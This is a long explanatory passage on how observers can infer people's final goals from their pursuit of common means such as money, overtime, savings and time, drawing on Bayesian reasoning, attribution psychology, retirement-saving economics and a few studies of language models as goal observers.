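Real savers behave less neatly than this. Ruth may keep a cushion of £50,000 on top of whatever she is saving for, in which case the house remains a possible goal until her savings reach £300,000. Worst-case distinctiveness also considers only which goals an observer can rule out. The overtime probabilities are never 0 or 1, so Ruth could accept or refuse every Saturday for the rest of her life without strictly ruling out any of her four goals. Measuring what an observer learns from acts like these requires probabilities.

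### Whether weak evidence adds up

But observers see more than one Saturday. Evidence that is weak on each occasion can become strong through repetition, because the likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply.

The arithmetic behind this objection is sound. Each acceptance favours the children over admiration by 1.2 to 1. If Ruth accepts 13 times, and each answer is independent of the others once her goal is fixed, the odds become 1.2 to the 13th power, or just over 10 to 1. Against the closer rival, early retirement, the same 13 acceptances give odds of only about 2 to 1. The probability that Ruth is working for her children is 56 per cent after 13 acceptances, up from 27 per cent after one, but still lower than the trust alone produced.

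Alan Turing, who worked on breaking the German Enigma code during the Second World War, added up weak evidence in units called *decibans*. One deciban is a likelihood ratio of about 1.25 to 1, and ten make a ratio of 10 to 1. Cultural Cognition's blog post *Anyone who doesn’t agree must be a Marxist!* reports that Turing thought a deciban was about the smallest difference in likelihood a person could perceive, a judgement based on code-breaking experience rather than an experiment. By that standard, one of Ruth's acceptances, at about 0.8 decibans, would be just too weak to notice, but 13 of them would give an observer who kept count more than ten decibans of evidence.

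But the multiplication works only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. *List of Properties*, a declassified paper on weighing evidence, states this condition for any hypothesis. Ruth's acceptances probably don't meet it, because many of them will share a cause.

Suppose the only thing that differs is whether she has a large mortgage. With one she always accepts overtime, and without one she accepts half the time, whatever her final goal. The probability that she has a mortgage is 0.8 if she wants to provide for her children, 0.7 if she wants to retire early, 0.6 if she wants to fund a cause and 0.5 if she wants to be admired. These figures give exactly the same probabilities for a single acceptance as before, from 0.90 down to 0.75. But the odds in favour of the children over admiration now grow like this:

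| Acceptances in a row | Independent answers | One mortgage behind them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.56 |
| 13 | 10.7 | 1.60 |

With the mortgage, the odds can never pass 1.6, however many Saturdays Ruth works. After a few acceptances the observer is nearly sure that she has a mortgage, and further acceptances add almost nothing. The mortgage is evidence that she is working for her children only because mortgages are more common among people with that goal (0.8 against 0.5). Even after a hundred acceptances, the probability of that goal would be only 31 per cent.

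Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found the same kind of ceiling for estimates whose errors are related. A set of related estimates is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and the upper limits on that number tend to be "remarkably low". If the errors of n equally good estimates all have a correlation of ρ with one another, the average of the estimates is as precise as that of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 13 estimates are worth fewer than 3 independent ones, and no number of them can be worth more than 3.33.

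Mortgages affect how much people work. Zator (2025), in *Working More to Pay the Mortgage*, studied households whose mortgage payments rose and fell with interest rates. On average, they adjusted their income by 35 per cent of the change in the payment, and more strongly when it went up. In a 2020 draft based on Polish tax records, Zator traced part of the extra income to after-hours contracts. If rates rise in January and Ruth works every Saturday until June, all those Saturdays may be the result of one central bank decision.

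An employer can also be the common cause. *Work Hours Mismatch* (Lachowska, Mas and colleagues, 2023) uses administrative records from Washington State to show that workers have limited control over their hours in a given job. Actual hours differ from the hours workers would choose by about 15 per cent on average, and are more often too short than too long. Low-paid workers face the tightest limits. If Ruth's normal week is shorter than she would like, she may accept each offer of overtime for that reason, whichever of the four goals she has.

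Neither study measured people's final goals, so neither can quantify how much repeated overtime reveals about them. But both give good reason to doubt that 13 Saturdays are 13 independent pieces of evidence. An observer would learn more from a few acts with different causes. If Ruth still accepted overtime after paying off the mortgage, or after moving to a job with longer hours, that would reveal more than another Saturday in the old circumstances.

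### When the pursuit of a common means reveals more

Four things make a person's dealings with money, or any other common means, more revealing. All of them involve acts that are improbable under at least some of the final goals the person might have.

Ruth's refusal of overtime removed 23 times as much uncertainty about her goals as her acceptance, but only because her goals affected how likely she was to refuse. If she refuses because she has flu, she would have refused whatever her goals were, so the observer learns nothing about them. Her refusal reveals the most when she could easily have accepted.

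**Giving up an unusual amount for the means.** Suppose the manager asks Ruth to work every weekend for a year, and the probabilities that she accepts are 0.20 if her final goal is the children, 0.15 if it is early retirement, and 0.05 for each of the other two goals. Accepting raises the probability that her goal is the children to 44 per cent and removes about 0.25 bits of uncertainty about her goal, some 75 times as much as accepting one Saturday. Desperation could still explain her acceptance, since someone with pressing debts might accept whatever her final goal.

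**Pursuing money past any use for it.** If Ruth has already paid for everything she was saving for and still works every Saturday, she may want money for its own sake. Suppose an observer thinks 3 per cent of people do, and that 60 per cent of them would keep working in her position, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. Her continued work is then strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 12, but it raises the probability that she wants money for its own sake only from 3 to 27 per cent. She may instead be cautious, have a goal the observer hasn't thought of, or be used to working on Saturdays.

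Something like habit can affect machines too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model that moved around a simple virtual world. When the model needed a key to open a door, it always collected the key and reached its goal. When the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. When only one of two paths held a useless key, it picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. Observers who saw only those runs might conclude that the model wanted keys, though it may have been carrying over a pattern from tasks where keys open doors.

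Spending money on one thing means giving up the others it could have bought, so a purchase can distinguish between goals that all required money. The trust was eight times as probable under one goal as under each of the others. Overtime worked to pay a single mortgage gave much weaker evidence, however much of it there was. But some purchases are themselves common means. If Ruth spends her savings on a house near a good school, she may want to help her children, sell the house when she retires, or impress the neighbours, and the observer will have to wait to see what she does with it.

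## How people judge aims from choices with shared effects

Most people will have a view about why a colleague took a new job, though few calculate likelihood ratios to reach it. In 1965, the social psychologists Edward Jones and Keith Davis published the first systematic account of how observers form such views, called *correspondent inference theory*. According to the theory, an observer compares the effects of the chosen option with those of the rejected options and ignores the effects they share.

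Suppose a nurse has offers from two hospitals that pay the same, and takes the one near her mother's flat. Pay can't explain her choice, because she would have earned the same either way, so the choice doesn't show how much she cares about money. Jones and Davis called the effects that differ between options *noncommon effects*, and here the only one is being near her mother. If the nearer hospital also paid £6,000 more, there would be two, and an observer could no longer tell which she wanted.

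Harold Kelley later generalized this into the *discounting principle*, which says that an observer should give less weight to one possible cause of an act when another plausible cause is also present.

A common effect, which every option would have brought, differs from a common means, which can serve many goals. The nurse's extra £6,000 is a noncommon effect, so under the theory she may have taken the job for the money, but the observer still can't tell what she wanted the money for.

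### Working backwards from a bag of candy

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether people reason roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Their model starts with how someone chooses between bags of candy. The utility U of a bag is the sum of what each candy in it is worth to the chooser, who picks bag j with probability

P(bag j) = exp(Uⱼ) ÷ (exp(U₁) + … + exp(Uₙ))

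People are more likely to choose a better bag, but never certain to. We can then use Bayes' rule to infer a person's tastes from the bag they chose, giving more weight to tastes that would have made that choice probable.

In a simplified example, each candy is worth 1 to the chooser with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4, so an observer initially expects candy X to be worth 1.4. If the chooser takes X alone when A alone and B alone were also on offer, that expectation rises to about 1.56. If the chooser takes a bag of X and A over a bag of X and B, it stays at 1.4, because X was in both bags. Jones and Davis's principle therefore follows from the model without being added as a separate rule.

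In the first experiment, 85 undergraduates sorted 47 cards, each showing someone's choice of an option that included an item X. For 43 students the items were candies, and they ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked X. For the other 42 the items were electric shocks to different parts of the body, and they judged how well the chooser tolerated X.

The table shows four of the candy cards. The model assumes five kinds of candy, so X starts with a 20 per cent chance of being the chooser's favourite.

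| Choice | Probability of the choice, whatever the chooser's tastes | Chance that X is the favourite | Students' average rank (47 = strongest evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and A, over X and B | 1 in 2 | 20% | 11.3 |
| X, A, B and C, over D | nearly certain | 20% | 12.6 |
| X, over A | 1 in 2 | 33% | 30.5 |
| X, over A, B, C and D together | about 1 in 1,556 | 90% | 44.4 |

Taking four candies over one is much like accepting a pay rise, since nearly anyone would do it whichever candy they liked best. Few people would take one candy over four unless they loved X. The students saw this difference and ranked only 13 cards below the choice of four over one. On the model's main measure, the expected worth of X, none of those 13 revealed anything.

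Across all the candy cards, the rank correlation between the model's order and the students' average order was 0.98, where 1 means identical orders. For the shocks it was 0.90, and the students agreed less with one another.

Unlike the model, the students treated a choice among bags that all contained X as slightly better evidence about X than taking the only bag available, although neither reveals anything about X. Jern and colleagues suggest that a single bag makes it obvious that nobody chose anything. Perhaps people treat an act that looks like a choice as weak evidence even when it provides none.

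### Rules that conflict

Before this model, psychologists described these judgements with rules. Darren Newtson tested two of them in 1974, using stories about how someone spends a Friday night. The first rule is that a choice is stronger evidence of what someone wants when the chosen option has fewer noncommon effects. The second is that a choice is also stronger evidence when the person gives up more noncommon effects to make it. In one story, a person babysits for a professor, which would win the professor's favour and also leave time to study. In another, winning favour is the only attraction of babysitting. Participants judged the second person more ingratiating, as the first rule predicts.

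The rules can conflict. Lee chooses a bag with candies X and A over two other bags of two candies each, while Rachel chooses a bag with only X over two other bags of one candy each. Lee gave up more, which suggests that he likes X more, but Rachel's bag held nothing else to attract her. Newtson's participants judged that the person in Rachel's position liked X more, and Newtson couldn't explain why. Jern and Kemp report in *Decision factors that support preference learning* that Newtson and others held that there was no logical reason for chosen effects to count for more than forgone ones.

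Under the model, each choice had a probability of 1 in 3 before anything was known about Rachel's and Lee's tastes, because each of them had three bags of equal size. If X is worth as much to Rachel as any candy can be, no other bag can be worth more to her than the one she chose, and she will probably take it. Even if X is worth that much to Lee, he may not like A, and one of the other pairs may be better. A strong liking for X therefore makes Rachel's choice more probable than Lee's, so her choice is better evidence of that liking.

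The second experiment repeated Newtson's six comparisons with candy and added two, making eight pairs out of six choices. Twenty people recruited online judged each pair, 160 in all. In every pair, including the one where the rules conflict, their average judgment favoured the same person as the model's prediction. The differences between the eight results were too uncertain to test whether the model also predicts their sizes correctly.

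To test rules fairly, Jern and colleagues listed ten features of a choice, such as the number of things chosen and the number of options forgone, and fitted a weight to each. For candies, even all ten features together couldn't match the model's order, although the model had no fitted weights. On cards left out of the fitting, the weighted rules reached an average rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.98 for the model.

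The model's advantage was smaller with shocks. A version of the rules that penalised large weights reached 0.88 on new cards, compared with 0.90 for the model, and a single feature fitted 21 of 39 students better than the model did. So the evidence against rules is strongest for choices among good things, which is the kind of choice that matters for money.

### Whether observers expect perfect choosers

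Someone who always picked the best option would pick the same one every time, so seeing a choice repeated would add no evidence. In the third experiment, 30 people judged eight pairs of choices designed so that both choices in a pair would be equally good evidence if choosers always picked the best option. Participants could rate the two as equal, but on average they favoured one choice in every pair, always the one the probabilistic model favoured. The participants seem to have allowed for whims and for reasons they couldn't see.

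Jern and colleagues doubt that people would make the same allowance for someone choosing between $10 and $20. The candy stories also didn't include a hidden cause like Ruth's mortgage, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice one. Such a cause could make repeated choices little better evidence than a single choice.

### When observers infer too much

Students sorting cards could see what each chooser had turned down. In ordinary life, observers often have to imagine the alternatives, and they may not try. Psychologists call it *pseudo-diagnostic inference* when someone asks how well an act fits one motive without asking how well it fits others. Such an observer sees that a devoted mother would accept overtime and concludes that Ruth is working for her children, though Ruth would be nearly as likely to accept it if she had one of her other possible goals.

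Jern and colleagues built this mistake into a version of their model that ranks choices only by how probable they would be if X were the favourite. It therefore ranks taking four candies over one as very strong evidence and taking one over four as very weak evidence. Its ranking had a rank correlation with the students' ranking of −0.51 for candies and −0.28 for shocks, so the students were not reasoning this way, at least with the bags in front of them.

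Other experiments seem to show people inferring too much. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) reviews three decades of research on this bias, which is the tendency to explain a person's behaviour by their character or opinions even when the situation explains it fully. In the classic study (Jones and Harris, 1967), students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. They inferred that the writers held the views in the essays when they believed the writers had chosen their side, and still did so, though much more weakly, when they knew someone else had assigned it.

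Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, reply that the weaker inference people draw from an assigned essay may be correct. It would be a mistake only if everyone complied with such instructions. When another researcher told students to write in favour of a controversial school policy, fewer than 70 per cent did so. An assigned essay is therefore still some evidence of the writer's views.

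In one model of these judgments, a person's inclination and the pressure of the situation add up on a log-odds scale. The example is a museum visitor who puts money in a donation jar while a guard watches. Suppose a generous visitor donates 73 per cent of the time when unwatched and a stingy one 27 per cent, so the generous visitor is about 2.7 times as likely to donate. If the guard's presence raises the generous visitor's figure to 92 per cent, it raises the stingy visitor's to about 62 per cent, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. Under much heavier pressure, both figures approach 100 per cent and the ratio approaches 1, and only then should an observer ignore the donation altogether.

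Walker and colleagues also cite a 1995 repetition of the Castro study by Michael Morris and Richard Larrick, who asked participants how likely people were to write such essays with and without instructions. The participants' conclusions about the writers were consistent with these estimates. This is good evidence that they reasoned coherently, but not that their estimates were right. The reply also does not address one of the causes that Gilbert and Malone list, an observer's ignorance of the situation. Someone who has never heard of Ruth's mortgage can reason coherently and still read too much into how she spends her Saturdays.

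People can also discount too much. In *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, Shaklee and Fischhoff (1977) propose that people look for causes until they have enough to explain an event, then ignore or dismiss the rest. In their experiments, knowing that one cause was present made people doubt that another was involved, and this tendency weakened when they were better motivated and had to confront it. An observer who hears about Ruth's mortgage may wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about admiration, when she could easily want both.

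### Language models as observers

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave a similar problem to two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. They described two invented currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana, and in one version said that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. This choice gives no reason to think that people like Tenits as such, because 28 Tenits are worth more. Yet every GPT-4o answer reviewed treated it as a preference for Tenits. Both models also favoured payments in Tenits themselves, about as much as when they were told that people had given up money to get Tenits. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it included a statement that people "tend to treat [the currencies] differently".

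In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case in which several goals share their early steps. Models were given some or all of a plan, such as moves in stacking blocks or delivering packages, and had to pick the likeliest from an average of about 14 goals. Given a tenth of the plan, GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, picked nearly five goals as equally likely, and the true goal was among them 67 per cent of the time. Given the whole plan, it usually picked one goal and was right 97 per cent of the time.

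Naming five goals is a reasonable response to weak evidence. But on the hardest problems, about robots moving cargo at a dock, GPT-5.4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, usually named a single goal after seeing 70 per cent of the plan, and was right only 31 per cent of the time. Over all the problems, GPT-4o's accuracy was 44 per cent with 10 per cent of the plan visible, 32 per cent with 30 per cent visible, and 45 per cent with the whole plan. Seeing more of the plan barely helped, which suggests that GPT-4o's answers came mostly from prior assumptions about such tasks.

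Observers can agree about an act and still start from different beliefs about motives. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports that a model can match people's moral verdicts while attributing different motives, and describes this as a difference in prior expectations.

People's prior expectations partly reflect their own wishes. Jern and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Yesim Orhun and Oleg Urminsky, in which people's attitudes to political candidates influenced how they thought others felt about them, even others who had voted differently. The candy experiments suggest that people recognise fairly well that shared effects are weak evidence when they can see what the chooser gave up. When a colleague asks for a raise, they usually see no rejected options and have little evidence of what she wants the money for. A man who would spend the extra money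 on his children may well assume that she would do the same.

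## Money and time: one behaviour, several motives

For decades, economists have studied a larger version of the problem posed by the colleague's raise. They can follow a retired person's wealth for years and still disagree about what the money is for.

In the simplest theory of saving, the *life-cycle model*, people save while they work and spend everything before they die. Retired people spend their savings much more slowly than this predicts. *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?* (De Nardi, French and colleagues, 2021) found that among American couples in the top third by income, typical wealth keeps rising until almost age 90 as long as both partners are alive.

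Suppose Ruth, the electrician, is now 75 and hardly touches her savings. She may fear nursing-home bills, expect to live to 100, want to leave the money to her children, or simply like being rich. Worrying about nursing-home bills or a long life is reasonable. *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks* (Lockwood, 2018) reports that about one in five Americans aged 65 will die before 75 and another one in five will reach 90, and that a nursing home costs about $84,000 a year on average. Any of these motives would lead Ruth to leave the money in the bank.

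### One dollar, two purposes

In 1981, Laurence Kotlikoff and Lawrence Summers estimated that a large share of American wealth came from transfers between generations. Franco Modigliani, who helped create the life-cycle model, replied that most of it came from people saving for their own later years. In *The Importance of Bequests and Life-Cycle Saving in Capital Accumulation*, Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2002) argued that nobody can generally separate saving for bequests from saving for later life. A dollar kept in case of illness will pay for the saver's care if she falls ill and go to her children if she doesn't. The three economists compare wealth to traveller's cheques, which people take on holiday just in case and usually bring home uncashed.

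Simulations show how much the motives overlap. In *Do the Rich Save More?*, Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004) simulated how much a household earning about $79,000 a year would save under different assumptions. In every simulation, the household saves for retirement and does not know how long its members will live. A negative saving rate means that the household spends more than its income.

| What else the household saves for | Saving rate at 30–60 | Saving rate at 60–90 |
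|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5% | −16.0% |
| Uncertain income and medical bills | 16.8% | −7.9% |
| A bequest | 17.2% | −2.9% |
| Both | 18.3% | −1.8% |

For the younger household, uncertainty adds 4.3 percentage points on its own, and the wish to leave a bequest adds 4.7 on its own. Together they add only 5.8. The bequest motive therefore accounts for 4.7 points if we count it first and 1.5 if we count it second, and neither order is more correct.

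There is still a clear answer to how much less Ruth would save if she stopped caring about a bequest. But there may be no answer to which of her dollars are for her children, even for someone who could read her mind, because the same dollars are for both her own care and the bequest. There would be an answer if she kept a separate account for the children and would go without care before touching it.

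The overlap also helps to explain some puzzling survey answers. Dynan and colleagues report that in a 1998 survey of American households, close to half said that leaving an inheritance was important or very important. But when asked for up to five reasons for saving, only 8 per cent mentioned their estate or their children, while 45 per cent mentioned retirement. Both answers can be honest, because people who would save nearly as much without heirs have little reason to list heirs among their motives.

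### Wealth as an end, or as power

A liking for wealth itself is most plausible among the very rich. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, argued that neither plans to spend the money later nor a wish to leave it to heirs can explain how much the richest households save.

In Carroll's simulations, households that saved only for their own future needs ended up with far less wealth than the richest real households, even when he made them unusually patient. People who mean to spend everything on themselves should also like annuities, which pay an income for life. Counting the value of their homes, households over 65 held on average about 55 per cent of their wealth in annuity-like forms, but the richest 1 per cent held only 10 per cent.

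Carroll's argument that the rich aren't saving for their heirs is weaker. Only 4 per cent of the richest households in a 1992 survey listed an inheritance among their five main reasons for saving, but the overlap that Dynan and colleagues describe could also explain that answer. Among the rich elderly, 23 per cent of those with children said they had spent more than their income that year, compared with essentially none of those without children. But the group included very few childless people, and they may have wanted to leave their money to charities or nieces.

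Carroll's alternative is a person who divides wealth W between spending C and keeping the rest, and who values both. In his worked example, the person spends everything if W is 1 or less. Above that, the person spends up to the point where another dollar of spending is worth exactly as much as another dollar kept:

1 ÷ C² = 1 ÷ (W − C + 1)

Extra spending loses its appeal faster than extra wealth does. Someone with wealth of 5 therefore spends 2 and keeps 60 per cent, while someone with wealth of 109 spends 10 and keeps 91 per cent.

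The equation doesn't specify why wealth is worth keeping. H. L. Hunt, once the richest man in the world, called money "just a way of keeping score". Cornelius Vanderbilt thought that giving away his surplus money would mean giving away control. Other rich people may want to rank above their friends or endow a university. Carroll argues that all these motives lead to practically the same saving behaviour, so the equation describes it well if any of them is right.

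Different motives can produce the same pursuit of money. This is the aliasing described earlier, and more years of bank statements would not reduce it. Yet the motives differ in what would satisfy them. A tax that took the same share of every fortune would not bother billionaires who care only about their rank, but it would matter a lot to those who love wealth itself. To tell a love of wealth from a love of power, an observer would need to see a choice between them, such as whether someone accepts a high public office that requires giving away a fortune.

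### The insurance that retired people decline

Lockwood used people's choices about long-term-care insurance, which helps pay for nursing homes and care at home, to separate the fear of care costs from the wish to leave a bequest. Someone who saves only because she fears those costs should find the insurance attractive, because it would let her spend much more of her savings. Someone who would be glad for her children to have whatever is left gives up less by holding on to the money. Both motives make people save more, but fear of care costs makes them buy more insurance, while in Lockwood's estimates the wish to leave a bequest makes them buy less.

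Lockwood's data covered 3,386 single retired Americans, followed for up to ten years from 1998. He simulated people facing similar risks and searched for the preferences that would make them behave most like the real retirees. He compared the two groups on 75 figures for wealth and four for how many people owned insurance at different levels of wealth.

Among real retirees, 5.6 per cent owned the insurance, compared with 4.3 per cent of simulated retirees with a bequest motive and 15.3 per cent of those without one. The gap between real retirees and simulated retirees without a bequest motive was widest among the richest quarter, where 12.5 per cent of the real retirees owned it, compared with almost half of the simulated ones.

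Lockwood's simulation matched the median wealth of each age group of retirees about as well without a bequest motive as with one. Without the motive, however, it predicted that 40 per cent of retirees would buy long-term care insurance, about seven times the real figure. When Lockwood also fitted the wealth of richer and poorer retirees, the results favoured a bequest motive even with the insurance figures left out. Retirees in the middle have the most reason to fear care costs, because they are too rich for public help and too poor to pay easily, but they saved too little compared with the others for that fear to be the main motive.

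In one of Lockwood's examples, a healthy woman of 67 has $200,000 and an income of $20,000 a year. If she saves as much as real retirees do, but only out of caution, she should be willing to pay up to $97,700 for the right to buy an insurance policy, on top of the premiums. With the bequest motive that Lockwood estimated, someone would have to pay her $7,400 to take the policy. Either motive could explain her savings, so declining the policy is better evidence that she wants to leave a bequest.

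This inference depends on her having no other strong reason to decline. Lockwood's simulation allows for the insurers' profit margin, their refusal to cover people in poor health, and Medicaid, the public programme that pays for the care of people with little money. It doesn't allow for distrust of insurance companies. A woman who just liked being rich might also decline, since the premiums would reduce her fortune.

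### Asking people to choose in imagined situations

In *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving*, Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2020) point out that people may want to be sure of good care and still turn down the available insurance policies because the policies are poor. They therefore used a survey. *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?* had also used one, because a strong bequest motive and strong caution explained low spending in retirement equally well.

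The survey questions describe an imaginary situation in detail and ask respondents to choose what to do with a sum of money. One kind of question makes them trade off spending on their own care against leaving a bequest. The respondents were 1,241 single people aged 55 or over with accounts at Vanguard, an investment company, and their median financial wealth was about $528,000.

Ameriks and colleagues combined the answers with data on the respondents' wealth. They estimated that, at any level of spending, an extra dollar was worth more to people who needed care than as a bequest. But when they simulated whole lives, the two motives mattered about equally for saving. One likely reason is that everyone dies, but only a third to a half of older Americans will spend time in a nursing home.

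Respondents had nothing at stake in these hypothetical choices, and they were much richer than most Americans. But the estimated preferences were also good predictors of saving in the Health and Retirement Study, the national survey that Lockwood used.

A later study with the same kind of questions, *At Home versus in a Nursing Home*, found that people value extra money more when they receive care at home than when they receive it in a nursing home. People who save for care may therefore be saving partly to stay at home, a motive that an observer who lists only "care" and "bequests" would miss.

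### What happens when both motives disappear

De Nardi and colleagues studied couples as well as single people, using data on 4,634 retired American households. Their simulation had to match both how many people relied on Medicaid and how much wealth they held. In the 2023 revision, they removed the reasons for saving from the simulation, both one at a time and together. The table shows how each removal changed the wealth of simulated retired households.

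| What they removed | Poorer household (25th percentile) | Middle household | Richer household (75th percentile) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bequest motives | +7.5% | +7.4% | −7.5% | −14.8% |
| Medical expenses | −60.0% | −21.1% | −0.4% | −3.1% |
| Both | −62.5% | −45.4% | −42.3% | −42.5% |

Removing either medical expenses or the wish to leave money to heirs makes little difference to the richer household's wealth, but removing both reduces it by more than two fifths. Either reason alone is enough for the household to keep most of its money. Without medical expenses, the household also no longer pays for its care, and rich households would set aside much of that money for their heirs.

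The increases in the first row come from married couples. When one partner dies, the couple's wealth falls by about $160,000 on average, mostly because some of it goes to people other than the survivor. If couples had no wish to leave bequests, the survivor would keep that money. These early gifts are also some evidence against a simple liking for being rich as the motive, since the couple could have kept all the money in the household.

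De Nardi and colleagues compared the two effects within each household and found that 53 per cent saved more for medical expenses than for bequests. The figure was 62 per cent among single people, but 69 per cent of couples saved more for bequests. Couples and richer households own most of the wealth, so bequest motives matter more for total wealth. The version published in 2025, by De Nardi, French and colleagues, keeps this conclusion.

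These estimates, among the newest, differ from earlier ones more on how much people want money when they are ill than on whether they want to leave bequests. De Nardi and colleagues found a bequest motive in single people about as strong as the one Lockwood found. By their estimate, a single person who was certain to die within the year would leave nothing if they had $29,000, but more than three quarters of their money if they had $100,000. Ameriks and colleagues found a stronger wish to spend on care than to leave a bequest. They contrast this with a 2016 study by Ralph Koijen, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Motohiro Yogo, which inferred from the insurance people hold that an extra dollar is worth less to people in poor health.

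None of the three simulations includes the enjoyment of being rich while alive. Carroll's equation applies equally well to wealth a person enjoys owning and to wealth left at death, so some of what these studies measure as a bequest motive could be enjoyment of owning wealth.

### Time as an ingredient

Money is useful only with time to use it, and Gary Becker built a theory on this in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965). He argued that people ultimately want things they make by combining goods and time, which he called *commodities*, rather than the goods or time themselves. An evening at the theatre takes a ticket and several hours, and a night's sleep takes a bed and about eight hours.

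The full cost of a commodity is then the price of the goods plus the value of the time, which Becker measured by what the person could have earned:

full cost = price of goods + hours × hourly wage

Suppose a home-cooked dinner takes £4 of ingredients and an hour of work, while an equally good takeaway costs £16 and takes 12 minutes to collect. If time is valued at a person's wage, cooking costs £14 and the takeaway £18 for someone who earns £10 an hour. For someone who earns £30 an hour, cooking costs £34 and the takeaway £22. The takeaway is cheaper for anyone who earns more than £15 an hour.

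An observer who sees a low earner cook and a high earner buy dinner might conclude that only the low earner loves cooking, when both want the same dinner. It is also hard to infer why people seek more free time. A man who stops working on Fridays may want to paint, look after his father or drink, and he may be able to afford the day off only because his wage has gone up.

The calculation treats an hour in the kitchen only as time taken from other uses. In 1975, Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter objected that people may enjoy or dislike the time they spend on household work, so an hour of cooking can be a pleasure as well as a way to produce dinner. For someone who likes cooking, the takeaway would have to be much cheaper to be worth buying.

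### What people do with more money or more time

Lotteries give some people money at random, so researchers can compare winners with similar people who won less. David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues made this comparison in Sweden in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017). Winners' earnings from work fell immediately, by about 1 per cent of the prize each year, and stayed lower. The reduction was similar for men and women, and across ages and levels of education.

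In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (2024), Mikhail Golosov, Michael Graber and colleagues found a larger response among American lottery winners. For each extra dollar of unearned income, winners earned about 50 cents less from work and paid 10 cents less tax on their earnings, so their take-home pay fell by 40 cents. In effect, they gave up that pay mostly for more free time or easier work, and spent the remaining 60 cents of the dollar on goods and services.

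So winners want both time and goods, but these results don't show what they want them for. A winner who goes home at three every afternoon has given up some pay for free time, and both can serve many different goals. It is also hard to tell why other winners keep their jobs, because most prizes are too small to live on for life.

Spending money to save time seems to make people happier, but many who could do it don't. Ashley Whillans, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 people in four countries for *Buying Time Promotes Happiness* (2017). Those who paid others to do chores they disliked tended to be more satisfied with their lives. In an experiment, 60 working adults in Vancouver received $40 on each of two weekends. They spent it on saving time one weekend and on a material purchase the other, and were happier after buying time. But when the researchers asked 98 working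 adults how they would spend $40, only 2 per cent chose something that would save time. Of the more than 800 Dutch millionaires surveyed, almost half paid no one to do chores they disliked.

These choices suggest that people care little for free time as an end, but their mood suggests the opposite. People may underestimate how much they will enjoy the free time, or feel guilty about paying someone to clean. They may also want things other than a good mood, such as more money in the bank. The experiment was small and measured happiness only on the day of the purchase, so it can't show which of these explanations is right.

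Recessions do roughly the reverse of a lottery win, giving people time and taking away their pay. In *Time Use during the Great Recession* (2013), Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis found that about half of the working hours Americans lost went to leisure, mostly sleep and television, and about 30 per cent went to unpaid work at home. This is only weak evidence that Americans want more television, because Becker's theory predicts that people with spare hours and little money will choose activities that take a lot of time and cost almost nothing.

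### Whether spending reveals more than saving

People save for many reasons, so how they spend their savings often reveals more about their goals than the saving itself, as when Ruth set up a trust for her children. But even a bequest can be a misleading sign of what the money was for. De Nardi and colleagues estimate that only 44 per cent of the wealth that retired people bequeath is voluntary. Lockwood estimates that a cautious woman of 67 who has no insurance and does not care about leaving a bequest would still leave about $103,600 on average.

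The share of a society's wealth that is inherited is also a poor guide to people's motives. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Bradford DeLong that inheritance made up about 91 per cent of wealth in pre-industrial Eurasia, compared with 43 per cent in a modern rich economy. They attribute the difference to early deaths and slow growth, and see no reason to conclude that pre-industrial parents loved their children more.

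What even Ruth's trust shows about her motives depends on its terms. Dynan and colleagues mention a popular kind that lets the owner draw on the money if she needs it and reduces the tax if it passes to her heirs. If hers was like this, it would suit a woman who mainly feared nursing-home bills nearly as well as one who mainly wanted to leave money to her children. A trust she could never draw on, even to pay for her own care, would be much better evidence that her children came first.

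## Information and social standing: tests with the usefulness removed

Experimenters can make information and social standing useless more easily than money, which people can usually spend on something. They can sell people a fact that can't change anything they do, or have an audience applaud a winner it will soon forget. People who want information or standing only as a means to something else should then pay nothing for it.

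Someone who pays for information or social standing that has no practical use, like a person who buys directions to a town they will never visit, probably wants something other than the usual benefits.

### What information is worth to someone who only wants to use it

The *instrumental value* of information is how much better a person can expect to do by choosing with it than without it. Suppose a prize of 100 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Someone who has to guess can expect 50, while someone who knows the right door gets 100, so knowing is worth 50. If the person has already chosen a door and can't switch, knowing is worth 0, because they can expect 50 either way.

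In general, if B(m) is the expected payoff of the best choice after hearing message m, and B₀ is the expected payoff of the best choice without any message, then

value of information = P(m₁) × B(m₁) + … + P(mₙ) × B(mₙ) − B₀

If the prize is equally likely to be behind either door, an informant who names the correct door four times in five raises the expected winnings from 50 to 80, and so is worth 30. If the left door is already known to have the prize nine times in ten, even a perfect informant raises them only from 90 to 100, and so is worth 10.

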